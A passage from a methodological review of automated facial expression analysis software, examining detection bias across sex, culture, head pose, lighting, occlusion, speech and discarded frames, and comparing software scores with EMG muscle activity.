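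### Unequal errors and real differences

One of these measures, demographic parity, compares how often a program gives each group a certain label, correct or not. In the four collections that Hosseini and colleagues used, about 53% of the women's faces had the label "happy", compared with 35% of the men's. On test images with the same mix, a perfect program would have a gap of 18 percentage points. The seven networks had gaps of 14 to 16 points, so they would count as fairer than a perfect program by this measure.

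*Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection* (Green, Shang and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to separate errors from real differences between women and men. They used the UNBC recordings of 13 women and 12 men with shoulder pain, and counted a frame as painful if its PSPI, a score that sums several action units, was above zero. Among the test frames, 23% of the women's and 11% of the men's were painful. The table shows the errors of four programs, calculated from the paper's counts.

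| Program | Pain caught, men | Pain caught, women | False alarms, men | False alarms, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86% | 94% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Vision transformer | 95% | 97% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Linear classifier | 83% | 91% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Nonlinear classifier | 81% | 90% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Every program missed more of the men's pain than the women's and raised more false alarms for women. This would happen if the programs gave women higher scores and used the same threshold for both sexes. The cause may be the training data, which contained 27,384 images of women and 20,630 of men after the researchers added artificial examples of pain. The women may also have expressed pain more strongly, making it easier to detect.

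The programs detected pain more often in women than in men, mostly because the women showed pain in more of their frames. ResNet-50 labeled 24% of the women's frames and 11% of the men's as showing pain, close to the true figures. A common fairness measure divides the men's rate by the women's, and a score of 1 counts as fair. ResNet-50 scored 0.47, but even a perfect program would have scored 0.50. To score 1, a program would have had to miss much of the women's pain or detect pain that the men didn't show.

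Error rates would probably be higher for new patients, because the training and test data included frames of the same people. The difference between the sexes is also uncertain, because it is based on 25 people, however many frames each one supplied. If recall varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for comparing 13 women with 12 men would be about 12 points, which is larger than any of the gaps in the table. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 70 women and 70 men.

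To tell software errors from real differences in expression between groups, researchers need human coding of the same frames the software coded, in every group, with misses and false alarms counted separately for each person. They also need intensity grades to compare how well the software detects equally strong movements. For example, if it detects 60% of slight smiles in both young and old people, but older people's smiles are more often slight, the remedy is a more sensitive detector. If it detects 60% of slight smiles in young people but only 40% in old people, it probably needs more older faces in its training data.

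Human coders may be biased too. Khan and Stinson cite evidence that people judge facial expressions more negatively when they see the person as racially different. Coders who record movements instead of emotions should have less opportunity for such judgements, but they still have to decide whether a crease is permanent or a brow has moved. Measuring muscle activity with electrodes would provide a check that doesn't depend on how a face looks.

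Researchers who know the error rates for each group can also correct the software's totals:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of movements caught − false alarm rate)

In the earlier example of two groups with the same AUC, the software flagged 3.5% of frames in group A and 8.3% in group B. The formula gives (3.5 − 2) / (32 − 2) for A and (8.3 − 6) / (52 − 6) for B, which is 5% in both cases. When a movement is rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can change the corrected estimate substantially. If the false alarm rate in group B were 7% instead of 6%, the estimate for that group would fall from 5% to about 3%.

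## Accuracy across cultures

Comparing countries is harder than comparing age groups, because people's faces, their habits and the observers who label the data may all differ at once. Suppose software reports smiles in 20% of frames in country A but 10% in country B. The table shows two ways this could happen, assuming no false alarms.

| | Country A | Country B, if detection is worse | Country B, if people smile less |
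|---|---|---|---|
| Actual smiling | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Smiles caught | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Reported smiling | 20% | 10% | 10% |

A researcher who has only the bottom row can't tell whether the software detects smiles less well in B or people there smile less.

Programs that name emotions can also make mistakes because of the labels they were trained on. If observers in one culture call a certain face angry and observers in another call it determined, a program trained on the first culture's labels will report anger in the second, even if it detects every facial movement correctly.

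Researchers often confuse cultural differences in expression with differences in how software analyzes faces. *Is Micro-expression Ethnic Leaning?* (2025), for example, compared a neural network's activation maps for Asian and non-Asian faces. For happy expressions, the maps highlighted both sides of Asian faces but only one side of non-Asian faces. The paper treats this as a cultural difference in expression that contradicts Ekman's theory of universal emotions. But an activation map shows which parts of an image influenced the network, and the network may have used different cues for the two groups even if their facial muscles moved in the same way.

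### Tests of detection in different populations

Very few studies have tested action unit detectors separately in different populations. No study covered here compared the same detector with certified coders in two countries to measure its misses and false alarms.

The AFFDEX developers ran the largest test by ethnicity, and the current version did about equally well on all five groups. Bishay and colleagues found that the previous version had an AUC of only 0.76 on South Asian faces, the lowest of the five. But ethnicity isn't the same as culture. Someone of Japanese descent in São Paulo may have a similar face to someone in Tokyo but quite different habits of expression.

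Other evidence suggests that some gaps remain. *DeepFN* reports that action unit detection fell by 5.3 percentage points across skin types and 9.4 points across datasets, though its method for normalising faces reduced both gaps. In *SynPAIN*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) ran FaceReader on computer-generated faces. It failed on 11.4% of the Black faces, 1.0% of the White faces and 0.8% of the East Asian faces, and the odds of failure for South Asian faces were 6.5 times those for White faces. Poor images are an unlikely explanation, because an automatic measure of picture quality gave all the groups nearly identical scores. Real faces might give different results.

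Namba, Sato and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Viewpoint Robustness of Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems*, tested OpenFace, FaceReader 7 and Py-Feat on 12 Japanese people. The participants imitated the expressions in photographs of six emotions, and two certified coders scored the resulting pictures and agreed well (kappa 0.81). OpenFace did best overall. All three programs detected AU12 (lip corner puller) and AU25 (lips part) accurately but had trouble with AU7 (lid tightener).

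Asking people to copy photographs is a sensible way to study detection, because it limits differences in how they express an emotion. But the study had only 12 people and no comparison group from another country. The poor results on AU7 may have nothing to do with Japanese faces, since ready-made programs also did poorly on AU7 in the American GFT conversations. The researchers set FaceReader to its model for East Asian faces, so the results don't show how well its general model would have done.

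Miya, Akaishi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence analysis of facial movements and satisfaction in online medical lectures*, cited this test to support using OpenFace on 78 Japanese medical students, though they noted that the dataset was small. They analysed ten minutes of video per student. Among the 39 students who watched a live lecture, OpenFace reported AU4 (brow lowerer) for an average of 5.8 minutes and AU7 for 5.0 minutes.

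The standard deviation for AU4 was 4.0 minutes. If the students' scores had been spread evenly from zero to ten minutes, it would have been only 2.9, so the scores must have clustered towards the two extremes. Some students may really have frowned for most of the lecture while others hardly frowned, or the software may have mistaken some students' resting brows for AU4. Hand coding a few minutes from each student would have helped settle this.

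### Movements shared by five language groups

Researchers who study facial movement across cultures have a strong reason to use software. One hand-coded study of Olympic athletes covered 35 countries but only 84 people, an average of 2.4 per country.

Srinivasan and Martinez (2018), in *Cross-Cultural and Cultural-Specific Production and Perception of Facial Expressions of Emotion*, used software to code 14 action units in each of 7.2 million images from the web. They had 821 English words for feelings translated into Spanish, Mandarin, Farsi and Russian, and entered them into search engines in countries where people speak these languages. Each action unit can be present or absent, so there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible combinations.

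They counted a combination as shared if it appeared in at least 100 images from every language group, and only 35 did. Another eight reached 100 images in some groups but not all, and only two of these were specific to one language, English. The researchers also found all 43 combinations in 10,000 hours of interviews, debates and documentaries from YouTube.

This is good evidence that many expressions occur in all five groups, but not that the groups use them equally often. A combination with 100 images in Farsi and 100,000 in English would still count as shared. A search in Farsi can also return a photograph of an American actor, which would make the groups look more alike than they are.

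The results also depend on the software's accuracy. If the images were evenly divided, each language group had about 1.4 million. Suppose 5% of them showed an ordinary open-mouthed smile, and the software wrongly added the same action unit to 1% of those. This would produce about 720 images of a false combination, seven times the 100 required. To guard against such errors, Srinivasan and Martinez manually checked that at least ten images per group showed each combination. This confirms that each combination exists in every group, but not that 100 of the images are correct.

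Checking detections also can't show what the software missed. If it rarely detected a faint movement in Chinese faces, a combination that included it could appear absent from the Mandarin group. Because the 14 units did not include AU14, AU23 or AU24, the study could not find cultural differences in dimples, tightened lips or pressed lips.

### Smiling in 31 countries

In *Large-Scale Observational Evidence of Cross-Cultural Differences in Facial Behavior*, McDuff, Girard and el Kaliouby (2017) used software to measure how often 740,984 people from 12 countries smiled and furrowed their brows in webcam recordings as they watched television advertisements. People from more individualist countries, where the culture puts more weight on independence, furrowed their brows more. They smiled more than people from less individualist countries when recorded in market research facilities, but less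 when recorded at home.

That reversal is hard to explain by the software detecting smiles less well in certain populations alone, because such a bias should shift the results in the same direction in both places. Differences in cameras and lighting between homes and facilities could still have contributed.

Girard and McDuff (2017), in *Historical heterogeneity predicts smiling*, extended the work to 866,726 people in 31 countries, all filmed in market research facilities. For each person, they recorded the share of frames with a smile during the advertisement that drew the most smiling. National averages ranged from 1.7% in Indonesia to 12.5% in the United States.

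| Country | Participants | Average share of frames with a smile |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 897 | 12.5% |
| Egypt | 13,018 | 10.9% |
| United Kingdom | 484 | 9.3% |
| Brazil | 25,795 | 7.8% |
| Kenya | 6,918 | 6.0% |
| Nigeria | 11,980 | 4.6% |
| China | 135,111 | 3.4% |
| Japan | 6,874 | 2.8% |
| India | 332,673 | 2.4% |
| Indonesia | 82,118 | 1.7% |

People smiled more in countries whose populations descend from many source countries. The correlation was 0.56, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for wealth, individualism and three other national characteristics. One theory is that people in such countries had to express themselves openly because they could not rely on shared customs.

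Girard and McDuff tested their smile detector on 1,333 people who were not in its training data. The ICC between the detector and human coders for the share of time each person smiled was 0.83, compared with 0.91 between human coders. Their frame-by-frame agreement measure implies that the detector and the coders disagreed on about 14.5% of frames, which is more than the average share of smiling in any of the 31 countries. The test videos may have contained more smiles than usual, which would leave more room for disagreement. These figures cover the whole test set, so they don't show whether the detector worked equally well in each country.

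Detection errors probably can't explain the whole gap between the United States and Indonesia. If people in both countries smiled equally often and there were no false alarms, the detector would have to catch American smiles more than seven times as reliably as Indonesian ones to produce this gap. Smaller gaps are much less certain. A difference of two percentage points in the false alarm rate would be enough to reverse the order of Kenya and Nigeria.

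Another problem is that each country had its own advertisements. This avoided language barriers, but as Girard and McDuff acknowledge, some countries may produce advertisements that make people smile more. Participants also watched between one and ten advertisements, and those who watched more had more chances to see a funny one. Since the researchers used each person's highest score, any difference between countries in the number watched would have affected the results.

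### Networks trained in Sweden and Japan

*Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* (Inagaki, Ito and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network trained on faces from one country works on faces from another. The researchers used photographs of 60 people from a Swedish database and 60 from a Japanese one, each posing a neutral face and six emotions. They trained 40 networks on each database and tested them on people whose photographs weren't used in training.

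| Training photographs | Tested on Swedish faces | Tested on Japanese faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 76% correct | 41% correct |
| Japanese | 50% correct | 75% correct |

Random guessing would be right 14% of the time. The networks trained in Sweden often labelled neutral and angry Japanese faces as sad, while those trained in Japan rarely labelled Swedish faces as sad.

Inagaki and colleagues then tested the networks on artificial faces, varying one action unit at a time. The networks from both countries associated AU12 with happiness, but they often responded differently to other units. The researchers suggest that people in the two countries may use different facial movements for the same emotion.

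That may be true, but the databases could also differ in camera, lighting and instructions to the posers, even after the researchers converted the photographs to greyscale, matched their brightness and contrast, and removed the backgrounds. The Swedish-trained networks did no better than chance on happy Japanese faces, even though both sets of networks associated AU12 with happiness, which suggests a technical cause. The artificial faces also had the skin texture of an average Swedish woman, so the Japanese-trained networks may have responded differently partly because the faces were unlike those in their training data.

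The faces in these databases were labelled with the emotions people had been asked to show, so the study doesn't measure how observers in Sweden and Japan would read the same face. A useful control would be to train networks on one Swedish database and test them on another. Culture would explain little of the drop to 41% if accuracy also fell from 76% to 45% in this test, but the cultural explanation would be much stronger if it fell only to 70%.

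### Similar expressions in similar contexts

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and their colleagues have carried out the largest studies supporting the idea that cultures share facial expressions. Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) describes one that used neural networks to analyse six million public videos from 144 countries. It found that 16 facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide. For example, people tended to show awe at fireworks, contentment at weddings and triumph at sporting events.

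*Study looks at the 16 facial expressions most common to emotional situations*, a news release reposted by Therapy Toronto, says that cultures share about 70% of the expressions they use in response to different situations. That misdescribes the 70% figure, which refers to the link between contexts and expressions.

A more serious objection is that the names of the expressions came from observers. According to the team's later paper, English speakers in India labelled the clips used to train its expression network. Such a network estimates how those observers would label an expression, wherever the video comes from. It can show that similar-looking expressions occur in similar contexts, but not that people in Brazil or Korea would give them the same names or feel the same emotions. For example, the news release reports that people showed "pain" when lifting weights, but many of them may just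 have been straining.

Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, addressed part of this objection by asking people what they felt. They collected 45,231 recordings of people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, reacting to 2,185 short videos. Participants described their feelings in English or Japanese. For many emotions, including amusement, fear and sadness, the correlation between the two languages was above 0.9 after correction for differences among people within each language group. The correlation for arousal, or how stirred up people felt, was close to zero (−0.07).

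The researchers then trained a model to predict feelings from facial expressions in one country and applied it to the other. It did worse than a model trained in the same country, but much of the difference disappeared when they adjusted the expression scores for each country:

adjusted score = (score − country's average) / country's standard deviation

Researchers concluded that people in Japan used similar expressions for similar feelings but made many of them less intensely. *Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information* (Chen, Messinger and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes movements that signal which emotion a person has from those that signal its strength, and reports that these signals vary between cultures.

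However, the adjustment would work equally well if the Japanese participants moved their faces just as much but the raters or software detected less of the movement. Suppose joy scores average 20 with a standard deviation of 10 in the United States, and average 10 with a standard deviation of 5 in Japan. An American score of 30 and a Japanese score of 15 would both become 1 after the adjustment, whether the Japanese expressions were half as strong or the measurement missed half of their strength. The second explanation is plausible because raters in the United States scored the recordings and the network had learned from raters in India.

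The results suggest that the measurements picked up useful information from Japanese faces. When the researchers averaged many people's expressions and corrected for sampling error, the correlation with average reported feelings was 0.80 in Japan and 0.70 in the United States. But only 61 people took the Japanese survey, responding to an average of 274 videos each. All participants were told to use their faces expressively, which may have hidden differences in how people react without that instruction.

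### Local readings of the same faces

Studies can measure differences in labelling directly by asking people in several countries to interpret the same faces. Srinivasan and Martinez showed images of their 35 shared expressions to 150 people, 30 from each language group, who described the emotion in their own words. The most common description was the same in every group for all but one expression. But agreement was often weak. The most common word for AU4 alone was "sadness", which people used only about 22% of the time. The study used an online dictionary to translate the answers into English, which may have hidden some differences in meaning.

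In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 5,833 people in six countries made 423,193 imitations of expressions from 4,659 photographs and rated, in their own language, what each expression conveyed. The researchers trained a neural network to predict each culture's ratings from the facial movements, regardless of what the person looked like, and identified 28 dimensions of meaning.

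This design is better suited to finding differences in labelling than training a network on ratings from a single country. It still measures what people think an expression means, not what they feel when they make it spontaneously. People may also imitate the same photograph slightly differently, so some differences in movement remain.

### A test that could separate the causes

To separate these causes, researchers would need to film people in at least two countries in the same situations, with the same cameras and lighting. Participants would report their feelings in their own language, because a clip that amuses people in one country may bore them in another. Certified FACS coders from each country would code the recordings, and both teams would code some of the same footage from each country to check that they used the same threshold for counting a faint movement.

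| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Software against human coders, separately in each country | Differences in detection |
| Human coding of people who report similar feelings in each country | Differences in the movements people make |
| Labels that observers in both countries give to the same clips | Differences in how people read faces |

Existing studies have parts of this design. Cowen and colleagues used the same videos and local self-reports, but did not have certified coders in each country score the reactions. *Development of the RIKEN database for dynamic facial expressions with multiple angles* describes a Japanese collection in which participants supplied 25 personal emotional events and described them in their own words. Coders were scoring 29 kinds of action unit by hand and had finished only eight people when the paper appeared. Because the events are personal,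 researchers in another country couldn't reproduce them exactly.

A full test would take a lot of work but is feasible. With 70 people per country, the margin of error for the difference in recall between the two countries would be about 5 percentage points if recall varied between people as much as in the earlier example on pain. Coding five minutes of video for each of the 140 people would take about 700 hours, and having the second team code a fifth of the video would add 140 hours.

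## Accuracy across recording conditions

A fair comparison between countries needs the same cameras and lighting, because a difference in either can change the software's scores even when people move their faces in the same way. The same problem arises when researchers compare laboratory recordings with video calls, or recordings made in different families' kitchens.

### Changes within laboratory ranges

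Beringer, Spohn and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability and validity of machine vision for the assessment of facial expressions*, tested FACET, a commercial program that is no longer available. They took clips of 21 people posing emotions and of one professional performer making single action units, then produced versions that differed in head angle, distance, brightness and resolution. They compared FACET's scores for each version with its scores for the original at the same moment.

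Only resolution had much effect on the ICC. Across all versions, the ICC was 0.85 for emotions and 0.71 for action units. It rose to 0.96 and 0.98 when the changes in resolution were left out, but did not rise when the changes in angle, distance or brightness were left out instead. These figures come from the full text, as reprinted in Beringer's *Executive Control of Facial Expressions of Emotion* (2024). The abstract gives 0.78 for action units, which matches neither 0.71 nor 0.98.

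The result is reassuring for a well-run laboratory, but it covers a narrow range of expressions and recording conditions. The clips showed posed expressions at their strongest. Most of the changes were digital edits, and distorting a flat image doesn't hide the far cheek the way turning the head does. The researchers left out clips of the performer filmed from 45° because FACET found no face in them.

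The form of ICC they used also ignores constant shifts, so it can't show whether dim light pushed scores below a fixed threshold.

### Head turn and camera height

*FACSCaps* explains that most methods treat the face as flat, like a sheet of paper, which works only when people look roughly at the camera. When a head turns by an angle θ, the horizontal position of each point in the image becomes

x cos θ + z sin θ

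where x is the point's distance from the middle of the face and z is how far forward it lies. At 30°, the eyes appear 13% closer together. A program that enlarges every face to a standard distance between the eyes will then stretch this one by 15%, so a mouth 65 mm below the eyes appears 75 mm below them. To the classifier, that could resemble lowered lip corners.

Camera height causes a different error. When a camera views the face from below, as on a laptop on a low table, points further forward appear higher. If the middle of the lips is 15 mm in front of the corners, a camera angled up by 20° raises the middle by about 5 mm relative to the corners in the image, and a neutral mouth seems to turn down.

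People also mistake head tilt for facial movement. In *The Mysterious Noh Mask*, participants judged a rigid mask from Japanese theatre. When it tilted upwards, they saw raised inner brows (AU1), lowered lip corners (AU15) and a raised chin (AU17), the same actions they saw in a sad expression.

In *FERA 2017*, Valstar, Sánchez-Lozano and colleagues (2017) measured how viewing angle affects software by rendering three-dimensional recordings from nine angles, including vertical tilts of 20° and 40°. All nine views show the same frames, so the base rates are identical and F1 scores are comparable. The organisers' baseline had an average F1 between 0.26 and 0.51, depending on the view, and found a face in 73% to 100% of frames.

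Training on such views can remove most of the loss. ARL, one of the detectors in the 2026 review of deep learning, was trained on all nine angles. According to *Facial Action Unit Detection Using Attention and Relation Learning* (2018), it scored 0.552 on the frontal view and 0.542 and 0.551 on two of the others. A real webcam, though, can be at an angle the detector was not trained on.

Ready-made programs vary more. *Viewpoint Robustness of Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* used four real cameras to film the same 12 Japanese people from the front and from 15°, 30° and 45° to the side. OpenFace got gradually worse as the angle grew. FaceReader 7's accuracy was steady up to 30° but dropped sharply at 45°, especially on the brow, eyelid and jaw movements that make up a surprised face. It also failed to analyse 12 of the 72 images at 45°, so its average at that angle covers only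 the easier ones. Another program, AFAR, gave usable results for only 16 of the 72.

Py-Feat was the least accurate of the three programs in the main comparison, but its accuracy didn't change with the angle. In *Py-Feat*, the program's developers tested a newer version on the same images and found that it detected AU9, AU12, AU17 and AU26 substantially less accurately at 45°. Even smile detection, which is usually accurate, is therefore less certain from the side.

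Moderate head turns now seem to reduce accuracy less than they once did. *Deep Learning for Facial Action Unit Detection Under Large Head Poses* says that the performance of earlier detectors degraded seriously when the head turned more than 15° to 20°. In *Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds*, the AUC for turns of 20° to 30° stayed within 5% of the value for smaller turns.

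Turning and nodding the head at the same time may reduce accuracy more than either movement alone. *Impact of facial landmark localization on facial expression recognition* (2019) compared how accurately programs located landmarks on neutral faces. One program's accuracy score fell by 10 points when people nodded and by less than 1 when they turned sideways, while another's fell by 1 point for nods and 4 for turns. Both scores fell by at least 7 points when the head moved diagonally.

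### Lighting

Light from the side casts shadows that look like creases, while very bright or dim light hides real ones. Multiplying the brightness of every pixel by 1.9, capped at the maximum of 255, turns every pixel that started above 134 pure white and removes any wrinkle in that area. Multiplying by 0.1 reduces the 256 possible brightness levels to about 26.

Py-Feat's developers applied factors between these two extremes to their test images. Accuracy fell only modestly for most of the toolkit's neural networks, but much more for the detectors that rely on edge patterns. These include Py-Feat's action unit detector, so a toolkit may find a face easily in poor light and still misread its movements.

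Neither this test nor the one on FACET recreated the light from a lamp on one side of the face or a window behind it. Uneven light could reduce accuracy more than an even change in lighting, because it alters the two halves of a face differently.

### Distance, resolution and video calls

Resolution matters because many facial movements are small. The table assumes a face 15 cm wide, a lip corner that moves 3 mm and a webcam that captures 1,280 pixels across a 70° field of view.

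| Recording | Width of face | Movement of lip corner |
|---|---|---|
| Full frame, 60 cm away | 229 pixels | 4.6 pixels |
| Full frame, 2 m away | 69 pixels | 1.4 pixels |
| One of 16 tiles in a recorded video call, 60 cm away | 57 pixels | 1.1 pixels |

In the 2002 test on interrogation footage, many of the brow movements that were hard for software to classify were smaller than two pixels. Newer detectors use texture as well as position, but small images also show less texture. Krumhuber et al. (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, found that face size in the frame, head rotation and motion all affected how accurately software recognised emotions across 3,812 clips.

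Video calls also compress the picture. Compression stores fine detail coarsely and records each frame partly as changes from the previous one, so it can smooth away a faint crease or delay a small change. *Robust Emotion Recognition from Low Quality and Low Bit Rate Video* (2017) reports a negligible loss of accuracy as long as the picture still looked good. But it tested recognition of emotions rather than individual facial actions, and a program may recognise a broad smile in a picture too smooth to show a tightened lip.

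Frame rate mainly affects timing. At five frames a second, a movement that lasts a tenth of a second is missed half the time. At 15 frames a second, it always appears in at least one frame. A low frame rate therefore leads to an undercount of brief movements, but the measured share of time that someone smiles is correct on average at either rate.

A video call can combine a low camera, a small picture and a connection whose quality changes from minute to minute. Researchers could measure the effect of transmission by recording some participants on their own computers and through the call at the same time, then running the same software on both recordings. Because the face and camera are the same, any difference in the scores would come from the transmission.

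### Glasses, beards, masks and hands

Anything that covers part of the face removes evidence, and its edges can add false evidence. The Py-Feat paper covered one region of the face at a time with a black patch and recorded which action units became harder to detect.

| Region covered | Units with lower accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eyes | AU1, AU2, AU4, AU5, AU6, AU9 |
| Nose | AU4, AU9, AU17, AU20, AU26 |
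| Mouth | AU4, AU12, AU15, AU20, AU25, AU26 |

Most of these results are expected from anatomy, but detection of AU4, the brow lowerer, got worse even when the patch covered only the mouth. The detector had probably learned that certain mouth shapes accompany a lowered brow. A beard or a hand on the chin could therefore affect the AU4 score even when the brow is fully visible. Covering the nose also made it much harder for the program to find the face.

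### Electrodes on the face

Researchers who validate the software often record facial video and electromyography (EMG) at the same time. EMG measures muscle activity through electrodes on the skin, which cover some of the areas the software needs to analyze.

In *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova (2026) showed 88 people 32 pictures of dogs, some of them visibly ill. After each picture, participants could donate part of their payment to an animal charity. Later they saw the pictures again and rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt (valence). FaceReader 8 estimated valence from their faces. Forty-three participants wore electrodes over the muscles for smiling and frowning, and the other 45 did not.

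| Correlation across the pictures | Electrodes | No electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| FaceReader valence with self-reported valence | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| FaceReader valence with frown-muscle activity | −0.48 | −0.83 |
| FaceReader valence with donations | −0.51 | −0.83 |
| Self-reported valence with donations | −0.77 | −0.96 |

In the second row, FaceReader's scores matched the measured muscle activity better in people without electrodes than in those wearing them. This is striking because muscle activity was measured only in the electrode group. FaceReader's anger and sadness scores were also lower in the electrode group, and they were associated with donations only in the other group. The two groups' average ratings and donations were nearly the same.

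Shepelenko and colleagues conclude that the electrodes made FaceReader less accurate. They are probably right, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The groups contained different people, and FaceReader sampled the electrode group five times a second and the other group ten times. Four people in the electrode group wore glasses and two had short beards, while nobody in the other group had either. Tape over the electrodes covered another 10 to 12 square centimetres of skin, so smaller electrodes might reduce accuracy less.

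In the last row of the table, self-reports predicted donations significantly less well in the electrode group, even though self-reports don't depend on a camera's view of the face. Part of the gap in the third row may therefore come from differences between the participants in the groups rather than from the software.

Shepelenko and colleagues also tested a correction in the group without electrodes. They subtracted each person's average score in the second before a picture appeared from the score during the picture. Like a resting-face baseline, this removes the effect of permanent facial features, but it also removes the effect of an expression left over from the previous picture. The correlation with self-reported valence rose from 0.71 to 0.87, and that with donations strengthened from −0.65 to −0.83. Anger predicted donations only after the correction, while the results for sadness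 barely changed.

These correlations all use the average response to each picture, which removes most individual error, so they don't measure how well FaceReader can judge one person. For example, if individual viewers' scores correlated at only 0.22 with the pictures' true effects, the average of 45 viewers' scores would correlate at 0.83, provided their errors were independent.

### Speech

Speech can move the mouth without expressing emotion. The lips press together for "p" and "m", round for "oo" and part for most vowels. Even if a detector codes these movements correctly, a researcher who reads pressed lips as annoyance will find annoyance in ordinary talk. A detector may also misclassify the wide mouth of "ee" as a smile.

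Differences in how much people talk can look like differences in expression. Suppose everyone presses their lips together in 15% of the frames in which they speak and 3% of the frames in which they are silent. Someone who talks half the time will show the movement in 9% of frames, and someone who talks a fifth of the time will show it in 5.4%. The more talkative person seems to press their lips together 1.7 times as often, even though both people have the same rate when speaking and the same rate when silent.

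Beringer lists the influence of speech as an open question about FACET. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues found that accuracy was about 35 percentage points lower on clips of actors speaking than on photographs. Speech may have contributed to the difference, but the photographs also showed stronger expressions. A cleaner test would have people make the same expression while silent and while reading a sentence aloud, with human coders marking both.

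Researchers can use the soundtrack to mark when each person speaks and analyse speaking and non-speaking frames separately. *Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions*, an online study that used OpenFace, took several steps to check whether speech had produced its results.

### Parents filmed at home

In *Quantifying the efficacy of an automated facial coding software*, Burgess, Culpin and colleagues (2023) tested FaceReader 8 on recordings that combine nearly all of these difficulties. Thirteen fathers and 14 mothers in Bristol filmed themselves feeding and playing with their infants, using small head-mounted cameras. Removing scenes with other people in view left just over seven hours of video.

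A human coder could see fathers' faces about 43% of the time and mothers' faces about 52% of the time. FaceReader detected them in only a quarter of that time. The causes of missed faces included dark rooms, bright windows, blur from fast movement, faces partly out of the frame, toys and cutlery in the way, and cameras worn so low that they covered the eyebrows. This left only 12% of the footage for comparing expressions.

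Even there, agreement was poor. The coder and FaceReader assigned the same category (positive, neutral, negative or surprise) in about 22% of frames. In 57% of frames, the coder labelled the face neutral and FaceReader labelled it positive. Labelling every face neutral would have matched the coder 62% of the time.

Recording conditions may not fully explain this. FaceReader labelled as neutral 29% of the faces the coder considered positive, but only 1% of those the coder considered neutral. Even a weak detector should apply the neutral label more often to neutral faces than to positive ones, so a fault in the settings or processing may have contributed. The low face-detection rate doesn't depend on those labels, so it is the more reliable result.

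### Bias from discarded frames

Burgess and colleagues deliberately kept footage that other researchers would have discarded. Discarding such footage is harmless if the software fails at random, but people tend to turn or cover their faces at expressive moments, so the discarded frames may show the strongest expressions.

Suppose the software can analyse 50% of the frames in which people laugh and 90% of the rest, and makes no other errors. The table shows its results for two film clips.

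| | Mild clip | Funny clip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual laughter | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Reported, with failed frames dropped | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Reported, with failed frames counted as no laughter | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

The bias can also go the other way. In the study of infants at 4 and 8 months, the software lost more neutral moments than positive ones, which exaggerated the increase in positive expressions with age.

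Excluding whole people can cause the same problem. *Illness Severity in Psychotic Disorders Amplifies Anterior Insula's Sensitivity to Unreciprocated Smiles* excluded two people because OpenFace lost track of their faces too often, and seven because the start of a smile could not be determined in more than 30% of trials. Such checks are sensible, but they could remove the people with the faintest smiles, who may be of most interest in a study of illness. *Influence of child and adult faces with face masks on emotion perception* excluded 22 participants, some for talking or eating during the task and others for poor lighting or covered faces.

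A simple calculation shows how much the lost frames could matter. If the software analyses a share c of the frames and finds a movement in a share s of those, the true share for the whole recording must lie between

s × c and s × c + (1 − c)

assuming the software is right about every frame it analyses. Take a movement that appears in 30% of the analysed frames. If the software lost 6% of the frames, the true figure is between 28% and 34%. If it lost 75%, as it did with the parents' visible faces, the true figure could be anything from 7.5% to 82.5%.

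Researchers can narrow that range by having someone code a random sample of the lost frames:

true share = (share analysed × rate in analysed frames) + (share lost × rate in lost frames)

For the mild clip, the software analysed 82% of the frames and found laughter in 12% of those. If a coder found laughter in 56% of the remaining 18%, the overall rate would be the correct 20%. The sample of unanalysed frames that a coder checks has to cover each group and condition separately, since the software may fail for different reasons in each.

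## Whether scores follow muscle activity and reported feelings

Coding the lost frames by hand can correct the software's totals, but human coders see only what the camera recorded. Researchers have therefore also compared the software's scores with the electrical activity of facial muscles, the emotion that a film or task was meant to produce, and people's reports of what they felt.

A program can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. Suppose someone smiles nervously during a frightening film, and the software codes the smile as AU12 and labels it "happiness". An electrode over the smile muscle would confirm the AU12, but "happiness" would not match the target emotion, fear. The label would match the person's own report if they found the film funny, but not if they felt uneasy.

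### Smile scores and muscle activity

EMG can detect muscle activity too weak to move the skin visibly, so it is a stricter standard than a human coder. In *Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding*, Chun-Ting Hsu and Wataru Sato used it to study facial mimicry, the slight and usually unintended copying of another person's expression. Fifty Japanese women watched another woman smile or frown, either live over a video link or in a recorded clip. Electrodes recorded activity in the muscle that pulls up the lip corners, while three programs scored the corresponding movement, AU12, from video.

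For each of about 3,000 trials, the researchers calculated how much each measure changed from the other woman's neutral face to her full expression. The table compares the programs' scores with muscle activity. Guessing would get the direction of the change right about half the time.

| Program | Correlation with muscle response | Same direction as muscle response | Delay behind the muscle, live smiles |
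|---|---|---|---|
| FaceReader 9 | 0.51 | 56% | 167–300 ms |
| OpenFace, without all-zero trials | 0.52 | 56% | 33 ms |
| Py-Feat | 0.34 | 55% | 67–100 ms |

A few clear smiles could explain why the first two columns seem to conflict. Suppose viewers smile clearly in 10 of 100 trials and barely move in the other 90. If a clear smile raises both measures by three times the standard deviation of their random errors, the measures will agree on direction in nearly all of the 10 trials and half of the other 90, or about 55 in total. Their correlation will still be about 0.45. The programs may therefore have followed the clear smiles fairly well and done little better than guessing on the faint ones.

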